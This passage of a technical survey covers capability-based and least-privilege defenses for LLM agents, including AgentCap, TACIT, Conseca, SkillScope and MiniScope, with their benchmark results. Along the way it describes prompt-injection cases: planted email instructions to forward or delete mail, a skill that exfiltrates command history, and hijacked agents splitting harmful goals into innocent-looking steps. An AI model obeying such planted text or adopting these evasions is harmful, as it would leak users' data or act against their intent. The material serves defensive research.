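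Splitting up the work leaves two weaknesses. First, the controlling program still holds all the authority it can hand out, and injected instructions can reach it if it is a model and the answers it receives contain free text. Accepting only a number from `reader` would block that route, much as the one-way channel does. Second, the number can be wrong, and an agent with legitimate access to the bank can still pay a fraudulent bill, because capability rules limit what each agent can reach but don't check whether data is true.

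### Signed chains of authority

Inside one computer, the programming language or operating system can make references unforgeable. A credential sent between companies' servers has to be a piece of data, so cryptography has to prevent tampering. *Macaroons* (Birgisson et al., 2014) showed how the holder of such a credential can restrict what it permits without contacting the service that issued it.

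The service has a secret key k and issues a token with an identifier and a signature, s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier). HMAC is a standard function that combines a key with some text to produce a code which nobody can feasibly compute without the key. To add a restriction c₁, such as "read only", the holder computes

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)

and passes on the identifier, the restriction and s₁, but not s₀. The recipient can add a further restriction c₂ in the same way. It can't remove c₁, because it would need s₀ and can't work backwards from s₁ to find it. The service knows k, so it can recompute the whole chain and check that the request meets every restriction. An agent with a credential like this could narrow it for each helper as the work went along. With GitHub's tokens, by contrast, the owner sets the limits when creating the token.

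*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) presents a system for language-model agents that also uses signed tokens. When a model proposes a tool call, AgentCap checks it against a written policy. If the call passes, AgentCap issues a short-lived token for that agent, session, action and resource, and a gateway verifies the token before the tool runs. In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment, and the agent must already hold a valid token for checking the balance.

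An agent can delegate its token to another agent in the same session. If the parent token covers action a on resource r, with a budget of b calls, an expiry time e and d further delegations allowed, the child's values must satisfy

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

Each delegating agent signs its step, and the gateway checks every signature back to the original token, so the chain can't make a grant last longer or cover anything new. But the action and resource must stay the same, so a supervisor can't reduce write access to read access, or a folder to one file, as E's facets or a macaroon's restrictions would allow. The budget condition also limits each child separately, so a supervisor with ten calls could give ten to each of two workers unless the gateway keeps a running total.

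AgentCap partly protects against the fraudulent bill. A policy can require that an argument, such as the recipient of a payment, be supported by a trusted source. The user's own request counts as trusted, and text from a retrieved document usually doesn't. This amounts to permission by designation in written form, since the agent may pay Alice if the user mentioned Alice. The same check would block a legitimate request to pay the bill in a file, unless the policy writer had decided to trust that file.

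Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the system on two collections of simulated tasks with planted instructions. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked versions in banking, travel, Slack and office work, and InjecAgent has 1,054 attacked cases. Figures are percentages, except in the last column, which gives the change in clean utility in percentage points.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success, without → with AgentCap | User's task completed under attack, without → with | Change in clean utility |
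|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6 → 5.1 | 73.6 → 74.9 | −3.1 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2 → 0 | 75.7 → 75.0 | −7.2 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2 → 8.6 | 74.1 → 62.2 | −11.7 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0 → 0 | 73.0 → 65.4 | −5.9 |

Successful attacks fell sharply. The losses in clean utility are harder to interpret because each setting had only one run and the clean sets were small. On AgentDojo, the losses were three and seven tasks out of 97. The attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o either aimed only to change what the model told the user, which no check on tool calls can stop, or used arguments and data fields that the policy left unprotected.

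Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote each AgentDojo policy from the tool descriptions and the benchmark's own user tasks and froze it before the test, so they knew which tasks were coming. The results show that AgentCap can enforce a good policy on an agent whose steps vary, but someone still had to list the allowed actions beforehand, a step the object-capability model was meant to make unnecessary. Even a careful author can get such a list wrong. AgentCap's policy checker found a customer-service policy under which no agent could ever get permission to delete a customer, because one rule required a combination of permissions that another prohibited.

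A comparison of AgentCap with Progent, which has a model write a policy for each task, suggests that it helps to wait until the agent makes a call before deciding whether to allow it. With GPT-4o, Progent completed 68.0% of AgentDojo's clean tasks and AgentCap completed 78.4%. Progent's policies often allowed only the argument values that the model had predicted from the task, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values. AgentCap checked at the time of the call whether a trusted source supported the value.

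AgentCap's handling of denied requests may suit unpredictable work less well. Each agent has a trust score that starts at 0.8. Every denied request multiplies the score by 0.7, while a normal outcome closes only 1% of the remaining gap to 1. The sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money. One denial at the start would reduce the score to 0.56, and the agent would need 79 normal outcomes before it could send money. This penalty would quickly restrict an attacker probing for gaps, but it would also restrict an honest agent that asked for one thing the policy's author hadn't thought of.

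## Can a programming language keep agent-written code within its grant?

AgentCap checks one tool call at a time against a list somebody wrote beforehand. In some agents, the model instead writes a short program that calls several tools, with loops and conditions, and ordinary software runs it. Such a program could fetch 40 issues, keep the ones that mention a crash and count them by month, without going back to the model at each step.

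Restricting agent-written code through the programming language suits work whose steps nobody can predict. If the language follows the object-capability rules, a program can use only the objects it has references to, so those references are the grant. The model can combine those objects in ways the user never thought of, and nobody has to list the combinations. A compiler can also check the whole program before it runs, whereas a monitor that checks single calls reaches the fifth only after four have taken effect.

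*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind, TACIT, built on the programming language Scala 3. TACIT is an MCP server, so existing agents can connect to it without modification. The agent sends it Scala code, and the server runs the code only if it compiles.

### What the compiler tracks

A function's type normally records what the function takes in and what it returns. Capture checking, an experimental feature of Scala 3, adds the set of capabilities the function might use, known as its capture set. For example, a function of type `String ->{notes} Unit` takes text, returns nothing and may use the file `notes`. A function of type `String -> Unit` is "pure", meaning that its capture set is empty, so it can't write to a file, contact a server or print anything.

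TACIT gives the agent's program private data inside a wrapper called `Classified`. The program can work on the contents only through an operation named `map`, which applies a function and wraps the result again. To protect the data, `map` accepts only pure functions. The program can also send wrapped text to a second model that the user trusts, perhaps one on the user's own computer, and get a wrapped answer back. If the program prints a wrapped value, the user sees the contents but the agent receives only `Classified(****)`.

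This program, which follows the examples in the paper, compiles:

```
requestFileSystem("/project") {
    val report = readClassified("/project/secret/incident.txt")
    println(chat(report.map(text => s"Summarise this: $text")))
}
```

This one does not:

```
requestFileSystem("/project") {
    val report = readClassified("/project/secret/incident.txt")
    val notes = access("/project/notes.txt")
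    report.map(text => notes.write(text))
}
```

The function passed to `map` has type `String ->{notes} Unit`, but `map` requires `String -> Unit`. The compiler reports that `notes` can't flow into an empty capture set, so none of the program runs. The agent receives the error message and can try again.

The second program may read the report and write to the notes file, but it may not let information flow from the report to the file. Odersky and colleagues point out that a sandbox permitting both steps would miss this kind of leak, because the data never crosses the sandbox's boundary.

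Capture sets also limit how long access lasts. `requestFileSystem` creates a reference to a folder, passes it to the code between the braces and invalidates it when that code ends. If the code returned a function that reads a file later, the function's type would have to include the folder reference. That reference has no meaning outside the braces, so the compiler rejects the program.

Some checks still happen while the program runs. For example, a path outside the requested folder causes an error only when the program reaches the line that uses it. The agent also chooses which folder to request in its code, so somebody has to make the library refuse folders that are off limits.

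### What earlier languages took out

Ordinary Scala has features that would defeat this tracking, such as unchecked type casts and reflection, which lets a program look up and call code by name while it runs. TACIT therefore compiles the agent's code in a "safe mode" that forbids these features. Designers of capability languages have long imposed similar restrictions. E, for example, bans forged references and shared global variables.

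*Joe-E* (Mettler, Wagner and Close, 2010) cuts Java down to a capability language. It removes native methods (code from outside Java that can ignore its rules), global variables that can change, and the part of reflection that opens private data. Less obviously, it also forbids error objects from carrying references to anything changeable, because a function that failed could otherwise give its caller access that nobody meant to share.

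The standard library was harder to restrict because Java lets any code open any file by name. Mettler and colleagues had to go through the library and disable whatever gave access without a reference. One method, `getParentFile()`, returns the folder that contains a file. By calling it repeatedly, a program with a reference to one file could reach every file on the disk. They consider this manual review a substantial weakness of their approach, because an earlier security review had found that E's equivalent list mistakenly allowed unsafe methods, and they couldn't rule out similar mistakes in their own list.

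*A Capability-Based Module System for Authority Control* (Melicher, Shi and colleagues, 2017) describes Wyvern, a programming language with no global state, unrestricted reflection or arbitrary casts. Every module (a separate unit of a program) receives the resources it needs as parameters, so a reviewer can work out a module's authority from the interfaces, without reading its code. Suppose a word processor gives an extension a logger that can write files. The reviewer only has to check that the extension doesn't import file access directly and that none of the logger's methods returns a file.

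Scala's capture checking is more permissive and allows global capabilities, because the type of any function that uses one must include it. This makes it easier to adapt existing software, which would otherwise have to pass every reference through each layer.

### How well do agents work under these rules?

Odersky and colleagues tested whether TACIT prevents leaks from a software project with a folder of access keys and confidential documents. They ran 131 trials per model: 120 paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 planted instructions, and in the other 11 the user tried to extract secrets, for example by posing as an administrator. Without the wrapper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. With it, neither model leaked anything. While under attack, Sonnet completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks and MiniMax completed 90.0%.

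The planted instructions were a fairly mild test, since Sonnet followed none of the 120 even without a wrapper. The 11 malicious requests are more informative, because MiniMax complied with eight of them when it had no wrapper.

TACIT also ran on AgentDojo with two other models. Of more than 1,800 attacks, one succeeded, a borderline case in which the agent booked the right hotel but showed the user reviews that recommended another. The agents completed between 40% and 69% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of work. The comparison didn't include an unprotected agent, so it doesn't show how many of the failures TACIT caused. CaMeL, a rival defense with its own interpreter, completed 81.4% of the office tasks with o4-mini-high, compared with TACIT's 52.9%, but TACIT did far better than CaMeL on travel tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

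A separate test used simulated customer service and real software bugs to compare agents that wrote Scala with agents that made ordinary tool calls. The figures are percentages of tasks completed, with tool calls first and Scala second.

| Model | Airline service | Retail service | Software bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8 → 45.2 | 53.3 → 57.0 | not tested |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4 → 61.0 | 75.1 → 77.5 | 43.3 → 41.7 |
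| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8 → 58.6 | 74.6 → 75.5 | not tested |

Having to write typed code in Scala hardly hindered these agents. But they had all the tools their tasks required, so the test doesn't measure how much a tight grant would hinder them.

The wrapper makes open-ended work harder. If a build log is classified, the model that plans the repair can't read it, so it has to write a program in advance for whatever the log might contain. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, offers a way round this. A program can leave a gap, such as `agent[String]("find the fault")`, that a model fills with code when the program reaches it. The compiler checks the new code as if a programmer had typed it there, so that code can use only the references available at that point. If the gap is inside `map`, a trusted local model can read the private text and write code to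 suit it, but that code still can't send the text anywhere.

LACUNA did somewhat worse than TACIT at both blocking attacks and completing tasks. Eight of 1,898 AgentDojo attacks succeeded. On 392 customer service tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. That 14-point gap is large, though Zhao and colleagues describe the results as on par. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is weaker at programming, the compiler rejected 89% of the code written for one group of telecom tasks. The loss in performance evidently depends on how well the model writes Scala, so it should shrink as models improve.

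### Tools that did not exist when the grant was made

An agent that writes code can save part of it as a new tool that nobody could have listed in a grant in advance. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) presents a runtime, the software that agents run inside, that limits what such tools can do. A new tool may add to the actions the model can request, but not to the agent's authority over existing resources. If an agent without permission to upload files writes a tool called `backup_and_upload`, the tool will make the backup but fail to upload it.

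To enforce this, the runtime lets generated tools reach files, networks and other programs only through the same checked entry points as the built-in tools. Checking at the resource matters because a wrapper that asks for confirmation before certain known tools run will not cover a tool the agent has just written. The rule also allows an agent that creates an object to receive a reference to it, much as E's rules give a creator the first reference to whatever it creates.

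Zhang ran 33 scripted tasks, many of which tried to gain authority through new tools, copied agents or saved states. The full runtime completed all of them with no unauthorised effects and no wrongful refusals. Three simpler designs, including one that asked for confirmation in the wrapper, each let 20 unauthorised effects through. The test used no model and the alternatives were deliberately basic, so it is evidence about where to put the check but only weak evidence about commercial products.

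The rule lets a tool do anything the agent can do, which is more than many tools need. A tool that adds up invoices can also make payments if the agent can. A tool's permissions can also grow after it is written. Suppose a web page tricks an agent into writing a harmful tool while the agent has few permissions. If the agent saves the tool and uses it in a later task with a broader grant, the tool gets those broader permissions too.

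Under the stricter object-capability rules, a new tool should have only the references its creator passes to it. With capture checking, anyone can confirm this from the tool's type. A function that turns a list of invoices into a number and has an empty capture set can't pay anybody, whatever permissions the agent has.

### What people still have to get right

All of this depends on software that the compiler takes as given. TACIT's core library is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and each outside service also needs an interface, typically a few hundred lines. An interface method that does more than its type indicates would let the agent's code exceed its grant in a way that no check on that code could find, as `getParentFile()` would have done in Joe-E. Somebody also has to mark the right files as classified.

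The compiler's guarantee ends when the agent starts another program. From then on, the only protection is a list of allowed commands, and Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox where security is critical. They give `sbt`, Scala's build tool, as an example of a command the list could allow. But `sbt` follows build instructions stored in the project, so it has the same weakness as GitHub's workflow files. An assistant that repairs failing builds may well need to both edit and run those instructions.

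Someone also has to choose the references the agent starts with. Zhao and colleagues say that their types enforce least authority but don't determine what that authority is. If the broken build turns out to need a second repository, code that refers to that repository won't compile. The error message names the missing reference, but a person or another program has to decide whether to supply it.

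Finally, type checking doesn't stop the agent from paying the fraudulent bill. In TACIT's banking interface, `sendMoney` takes the recipient as ordinary text, so a payment to a fraudster compiles just as a rent payment does. A programmer could define a stricter type, `Payee`, whose values come only from the user's address book. That would stop the fraud, but it would also stop the agent from paying a new plumber.

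## Can the right permissions be inferred from the wording of a task?

A compiler can enforce an agent's permissions, but somebody still has to choose them. At the start, the best evidence of which permissions the agent needs is the user's request. If software could infer the permissions from the request, nobody would have to list them for each task. Researchers tried something similar with phone apps more than a decade ago.

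### What an app's description reveals

When someone installed an Android app in the early 2010s, the phone listed the permissions the app requested. The app store also described the app in ordinary language. *WHYPER* (Pandita, Xiao and colleagues, 2013) presented software that, for each permission, searched the description for a sentence explaining why the app needed it.

WHYPER parses each sentence into a tree that separates actions from the things they affect. It then compares the tree with a small map of the items and actions related to a permission, which Pandita and colleagues built from Android's programming documentation. The map for reading contacts includes items such as email addresses and actions such as sending. A sentence about sharing a yoga exercise with friends by email therefore counts as a reason to read contacts, even without the word "contacts".

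The test covered 581 apps and three permissions, for contacts, the calendar and the microphone. Of the sentences WHYPER picked out, 82.8% gave a reason for the permission, and it found 81.5% of the sentences that human readers had marked. Most of its mistakes came from a lack of common-sense knowledge. It treated "You can now turn recordings into ringtones" as a reason to record sound. It also missed a candle app's instruction to blow into the microphone, because nothing in the documentation connects blowing with recording.

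Two systems from 2014 learned from large collections of apps instead. AutoCog, described in the patent application *System And Method For Determining Description-to-permission Fidelity In Mobile Applications* (Chen, Qu and Rastogi, 2015), extracts pairs of phrases, such as "scan" and "barcode", and measures which pairs tend to occur in the descriptions of apps that request a given permission. *Checking App Behavior Against App Descriptions* (Gorla, Tavecchia and colleagues, 2014) presents CHABADA, which sorted 22,521 apps into 32 groups by the topics of their descriptions and looked for apps whose access was unusual for their group. A guide to London restaurants stood out among the travel apps because it retrieved the user's account details, which it covertly sent to an advertising service. CHABADA also flagged 56% of a set of malicious apps without having been trained on any malware. *Understanding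 Privacy Awareness in Android App Descriptions* (Feichtner and Gruber, 2020), a later study of 77,000 descriptions, reports precision of 71% to 93%, depending on the group of permissions.

Permissions are harder to infer from an agent's task than from an app's description. A developer advertises everything the app does, in about 17 sentences on average in the WHYPER sample, whereas a user may write one sentence about the result they want. An app also comes with a list of permissions, so the software only has to judge whether the text supports each one, while for an agent it has to produce the list. Errors are also more serious for an agent, since a mistake by WHYPER only gives a person a misleading hint.

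Least privilege allows an app only the permissions it can't work without, and even a perfect reading of the app's description wouldn't identify them. Pandita and colleagues point out that an app can read the address book directly, which requires a permission, or open Android's own address book and let the user pick a contact, which requires none. The same description fits both designs, so it can show only that the permission is plausible, which was enough for WHYPER.

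### A policy written from trusted text only

A language model can write a whole policy from a request. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system from Google in which a model separate from the agent reads the request, the tools' documentation and some trusted context, meaning information that the developer believes an attacker can't influence. In the prototype, this context includes the names of the user's files and the addresses in the user's mailbox, but not the contents of the files or emails. The model then writes a policy that gives, for each operation, a yes or no, a condition on the arguments and a reason in plain English. Ordinary code then checks every action the agent proposes against the policy.

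Instructions hidden in an email can't alter the policy, because the model that writes the policy never sees the email. They may still hijack the agent, but the code that enforces the policy won't make an exception, however the instructions are worded. When the code blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested the prototype on 20 file and email tasks, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now well out of date. They also planted an email with a request to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to a certain address. The figures are averages over five runs.

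| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | no |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 | no |
| Fixed: no changes of any kind | 0.0 | yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | yes |

Conseca let the agent do about as much as the loose fixed policy did, and it blocked the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had asked the agent to do what urgent emails requested. This was a demonstration with a single planted email, so it gives little evidence of how well Conseca would resist a determined attacker.

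Two tasks were lost on average because Conseca's policies blocked steps that the agent had planned but that the task didn't strictly require, such as creating an empty summary file before writing to it. The agent then failed to make progress.

Conseca has more trouble when the necessary actions depend on data that the policy-writing model isn't allowed to read. Tsai and Bagdasarian's example is a request to carry out the tasks in a manager's email, which is action-open. Keeping the email from the model protects the policy but also prevents it from identifying the tasks. A developer can relax this restriction a little by trusting more of the data. For example, if the model may read the addresses at a monitored company domain, it can limit the agent to one team's address instead of the whole company. But even an email address can be long enough to hold an instruction.

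Conseca also checks each action separately, so it would let an agent send ten thousand emails, which is harmful, because each email passes on its own. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes how a hijacked agent could exploit this by working out what the policy is likely to permit and dividing a harmful goal into steps that each look innocent.

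### How often does the guess fit the task?

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) compared generated policies with correct answers, which the Conseca trial didn't do. It used 600 synthetic workplace tasks from six departments of a fictional company. Each task had a label listing the minimum permissions it needed from a set of 15, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Independent experts who relabelled tasks agreed almost completely with the original labels.

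Noyan trained the language model RoBERTa-large on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the remaining 100. The model has 355 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and training took about 14 minutes on one graphics chip. For comparison, Noyan also tested a simple method based on word frequencies and Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic that received the list of permissions and six examples.

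| Result on 100 test tasks | Word frequencies | Claude Haiku 4.5 | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks given a permission they didn't need | 33% | 42% | 23% |
| Tasks denied a permission they needed | 43% | 11% | 21% |
| Excess weight per task | 0.95 | 1.12 | 0.63 |
| Precision | 0.765 | 0.842 | 0.897 |
| F1 | 0.70 | 0.886 | 0.881 |

Excess weight is the sum of the unneeded permissions, counting each high-risk one as 3, each medium-risk one as 2 and each low-risk one as 1. F1 combines precision with the share of needed permissions that the model found. The two language models tie on F1 but make different errors. Haiku granted unneeded permissions in two tasks out of five, while RoBERTa would have held up one task in five by leaving out a permission it needed. Noyan prefers RoBERTa's errors for a security check, because a missing permission gives an attacker nothing to use. Someone whose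 agent works unattended overnight might reasonably prefer Haiku's.

The model gives each permission a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the system grants the permission if the score passes a cutoff. For RoBERTa's results in the table, the cutoff is 0.7 for high-risk permissions, 0.5 for medium-risk and 0.3 for low-risk. A score of 0.6 is enough for a medium-risk permission but too low for reading a database, which is high-risk. This resembles the earlier decision rule, except that a model's confidence score isn't necessarily a true probability.

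Noyan tried six sets of cutoffs, of which these five show the range. "Covered" means that the task received everything it needed.

| Cutoffs (high / medium / low risk) | RoBERTa: covered | RoBERTa: excess weight | RoBERTa: precision | Haiku: covered | Haiku: excess weight | Haiku: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 84% | 0.97 | 0.832 | 90% | 2.88 | 0.697 |
| 0.5 for all | 78% | 0.65 | 0.898 | 89% | 1.12 | 0.848 |
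| 0.7 / 0.5 / 0.3 | 79% | 0.63 | 0.897 | 89% | 1.12 | 0.842 |
| 0.8 / 0.6 / 0.4 | 79% | 0.53 | 0.915 | 86% | 0.91 | 0.865 |
| 0.8 for all | 73% | 0.42 | 0.941 | 78% | 0.67 | 0.895 |

A single cutoff of 0.5 did practically as well as the 0.7/0.5/0.3 tiers. But the stricter tiers that Noyan recommends, 0.8/0.6/0.4, reduced RoBERTa's excess weight by about a fifth compared with the single cutoff, without blocking more tasks.

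Before running the experiments, Noyan decided that a model fit for real use must under-grant fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90. Neither model met both conditions at any setting. RoBERTa reached the required precision, but at best it still under-granted 16% of tasks. Haiku just missed the other condition, under-granting 10% of tasks with a precision of only 0.697. Replacing RoBERTa's predictions about outside email with a fixed list of allowed cases reduced under-grants from 21% to 18%, but at that rate an employee who gave the system ten tasks a day would still see about two of them stall.

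### What the 84% measures

Noyan also calculated how much exposure the system removes compared with giving every agent all 15 permissions. With four high-risk, eight medium-risk and three low-risk permissions, the full set weighs

4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31

Limiting each agent to what its department may use removes an average of 8.65 of those 31 points, or 27.9%. Adding the classifier, at the recommended cutoffs, raises the reduction to 84.4%. The classifier alone removes 84.2%, which is a good argument for fitting permissions to the task instead of the department.

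The percentage is a misleading measure of accuracy, though, because it also rises when the system removes permissions that the task needs. A system that granted nothing would score 100%. The last 0.2 points came from two tasks in which the department limit wrongly removed a necessary permission.

Noyan's figures allow an estimate of a perfect classifier's score. With the classifier alone, the average task kept 4.89 points of permissions, of which 0.53 were unneeded. The average task therefore needed the other 4.36 points, plus any the classifier had wrongly withheld. It wrongly withheld something in 21 of 100 tasks, which adds at least 0.21 points to the average. A perfect classifier would have left at least 4.57 of the 31 points, for a score of at most 85%. An imperfect classifier can score close to this maximum because its over-grants and under-grants partly cancel out.

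Some of the errors come from how the permissions are defined. Reading a database accounted for 34% of the excess weight, and Noyan argues that no classifier could get this permission right because it covers both harmless and dangerous reads. Splitting it by the sensitivity of the data would help with over-grants. It is less clear that finer permissions would have met the standard, because the obstacle there was under-grants, which were spread almost evenly over twelve permissions. Finer permissions also depend on details that the wording of a task may not include. "Check last month's orders" implies a database read but doesn't indicate whether the table contains customers' home addresses.

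A more basic problem is that each task had only one correct answer. In the example of the report with a local and a hosted plan, a label based on the local plan would mark the hosted plan's permissions wrong both for including the upload and for leaving out the local program. The experts' agreement shows that people given the same list choose the same permissions, but it doesn't show that an agent would need them, since no agent carried out the tasks. Some of the 21% might have been completed with another plan, and some tasks with every permission on the label might have failed because the agent chose a plan that needed others.

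### Taking an action away to see if it was needed

Another way to find out whether a task needs an action is to run the task without it. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that users install to give an agent a ready-made procedure. One real skill logs the user's focus sessions. When the user asks for a graph of the last seven days, the skill also directs the agent to send the report, details of the computer and the history of typed commands to an outside Telegram account.

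SkillScope maps the steps in a skill's instructions and code and picks out suspicious ones. It then generates requests that would lead an agent to each suspicious step, and runs every request twice in an isolated environment, once with the step and once without it. A model compares the two runs. An action counts as over-privileged if the request didn't authorise it, or if the task succeeds just as well without it. The verdict therefore depends on the request. For example, sending a report to a server is acceptable if the user asked to synchronise it, but not if they only wanted a summary.

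In a test on 200 hand-labelled skills, SkillScope found 95% of the over-privileged ones, and 94% of the skills it flagged were over-privileged. When Wu and colleagues had a model judge necessity without seeing the runs, those figures fell to 82% and 77%. Reading alone evidently misses a good deal that running the task reveals. Even with the runs, SkillScope wrongly flagged 33 of the 230 legitimate pairings of action and task in the test, about one in seven, so removing everything it flags would break some legitimate work. It found 6,590 over-privileged skills among 68,312 from public marketplaces, nearly one in ten.

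The test can fail in two ways when a task allows more than one plan. Suppose an agent looks up a phone number in both the address book and an old email. The task still succeeds if either step is removed, so the test counts each as unnecessary, although the agent needs one of them. The test would also count the upload in the hosted plan as necessary, because the report fails without it. The separate check on authorisation may catch that second case.

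Testing by removal also requires someone to run the task beforehand. That is worthwhile for a skill that thousands of people will install, and Wu and colleagues expect marketplaces to run the analysis once per version. Running the task beforehand is much less practical for a request one person will make once.

### Learning from what agents used before

Organisations can also base a grant on records of past use. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends this for agents. AWS's Access Analyzer tool reads the logs of what an account has done and generates a policy that permits only those operations. For an agent that reconciles the same accounts every night, a few weeks of logs may be better evidence of the permissions it needs than any description of the job.

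Logs contain no evidence about tasks that nobody has run before, and those are the tasks for which an open-ended agent most needs a good guess about permissions. If last month's build failures all came from source files, a policy based on those logs would block the first repair that involves a workflow file. Logs also record what an agent used, which may be more than it needed. If an agent habitually chooses an overly powerful tool, its log will appear to justify that choice. If an attacker hijacked the agent during the recording, the attacker's actions become part of the baseline. AutoCog and CHABADA have a similar weakness, since they learn what is normal from apps that may request more access than they need.

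AWS warns against fixing each error an agent hits by adding a permission without investigating first, because the added permissions pile up and nobody revokes them.

### Ambiguous requests and poisoned ones

Many requests can be read in several ways. All 20 of the Conseca tasks involved some judgement, such as deciding which files are "important". Software that turns such a word into permissions can read it broadly and grant too much, read it narrowly and grant too little, or ask the user. Asking works well when the user knows the answer, such as which of two colleagues called Sam they meant. It doesn't help with the failing build, because the user doesn't know which file is at fault either.

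In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue for deciding permissions at each tool call. By then the agent has planned, read documents and generated the call's arguments, so the action may differ greatly from the original request. MiniScope takes a middle course by working from the agent's proposed plan. Later evidence is more specific but less trustworthy, because untrusted text may already have influenced the plan or the call.

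The request can contain an attacker's text. A user may paste in a stranger's email and ask the agent to deal with it, or a supervising agent that has read a malicious web page may write the task description for a helper. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier would "faithfully over-grant on a poisoned description". How often this would happen is unknown, because all 600 tasks were legitimate.

As a safeguard, Noyan added three rules that forbid certain combinations of permissions, whatever the wording of the task. One of them removes web access from any agent that can also read uploaded files. The rules made no difference while the RoBERTa classifier was in use, because its grants never contained a forbidden pair. Noyan then removed the classifier, leaving each agent with everything its department may use. The rules reduced the weight of that grant by 11.5% to 13.6% in three departments and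 did not reduce it in the other three. They also blocked between 6% and 31% of the three departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all of the blocked tasks would have used only one permission from the forbidden pair. That is a lot of legitimate work to block for a modest reduction, and it suggests that rules about combinations work badly on a grant that has not first been fitted to the task.

### Can the user check the result?

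If software can misread a request, the user might catch the mistake by reviewing the policy before the agent starts. Conseca offers this as an option, and the plain-English reasons are there to help. But the code enforces the conditions and ignores the reasons, and the two can differ. In Tsai and Bagdasarian's own example, a user called Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and reply to the urgent ones. The policy for sending email looks like this:

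| Part of the email | Reason given | Condition enforced | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | must be Alice | contains "alice" | "malice" would also pass |
| Recipient | must be on the list of work contacts | is a work address | work addresses missing from the list would also pass |
| Subject | must contain "urgent" | contains "urgent" in lower case | "URGENT" would fail |

The condition on the subject line is the weakest of the three. A normal reply to an urgent message headed "Server down" would fail it, while a hijacked agent could satisfy it by putting "urgent" in the subject line of any email. A user who read only the reasons would probably approve the policy, and few users could find these faults by reading the conditions. Pandita and colleagues reported in 2013 that most phone users didn't understand what permissions represent, even when they looked at the list.

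One remedy is to let users edit the scope of the grant in terms they recognise. Alice would see the names of the people the agent may write to, instead of a text-matching pattern, and could cross some out. This should work for recipients, folders and spending limits, which users know more about than any model does. It would work less well for permission to edit workflow files, because a user would first have to know why those files are dangerous.

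Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest storing ready-made policies, or templates, for common situations, mainly to save the seconds a model takes to write a new one. An expert could also check each template once for everyone who uses it. A template for "pay this bill" might permit one payment and leave only the payee and a maximum amount to fill in. Templates are less useful for more unusual tasks, and software still has to match each request to the right one.

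A policy language with formal semantics, in which every rule has an exact mathematical meaning, would allow software to do part of the checking. Tsai and Bagdasarian propose giving the reasons a fixed structure as well, so that a program could confirm that each condition matches its reason. It would detect, for example, that "contains alice" is looser than "is Alice". It could also prove general properties of a policy, such as that the agent can never send email outside the company. The proof would not establish that Alice wants this restriction, which would prevent the agent from emailing a reply if the most urgent message in her inbox came from a customer.

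## Should a permission cover a service, a tool or one exact call?

The policy for Alice's email set conditions on the sender, recipient and subject of each message. Few services offer permissions that narrow. A user who connects an agent to a mailbox or a bank can usually permit it to send mail or transfer money, but not limit it to one message or payment. MiniScope uses the broad permissions that services offer and searches for the smallest combination that covers the agent's plan. PAuth permits only the exact calls that a task implies. PACT checks where each argument in a call came from.

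### The smallest set of scopes

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) starts from services' public documentation, which lists the methods (individual operations) that each OAuth scope permits. It ranks one scope as broader than another if the first permits every method that the second does and more. It compares methods because scope names can mislead. In Google Calendar, the scope `events.readonly` sounds broader than `events.public.readonly` but permits fewer methods.

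The agent submits its plan as a list of calls, and MiniScope finds the set of scopes that covers them all with the lowest total weight. A scope's weight is the number of methods it permits. MiniScope solves this as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Each scope has a variable that is 1 if the grant includes the scope and 0 if it doesn't.

Take a simplified mailbox with four scopes:

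| Scope | Methods it permits | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read (r) | list, read | 2 |
| Send (s) | send | 1 |
| Modify (m) | list, read, send, move to trash | 4 |
| Full (f) | list, read, send, move to trash, delete | 5 |

The user asks the agent to reply to the latest email, so the plan needs to list, read and send. The program is:

minimise 2r + s + 4m + 5f

subject to r + m + f ≥ 1 (some scope permits listing and reading)

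and s + m + f ≥ 1 (some scope permits sending)

The answer is r = s = 1, with a cost of 3. The modify scope would also work, but its cost is 4.

Suppose the email contains a planted instruction to delete it after replying, as in an example from Zhu and colleagues. If the agent adds the deletion to its plan, MiniScope has to ask the user for full access, because only the full scope covers deletion. A user who only wanted a reply has good reason to refuse. But if the planted instruction is to send a second email to a stranger, MiniScope doesn't ask the user, because the send scope already covers it.

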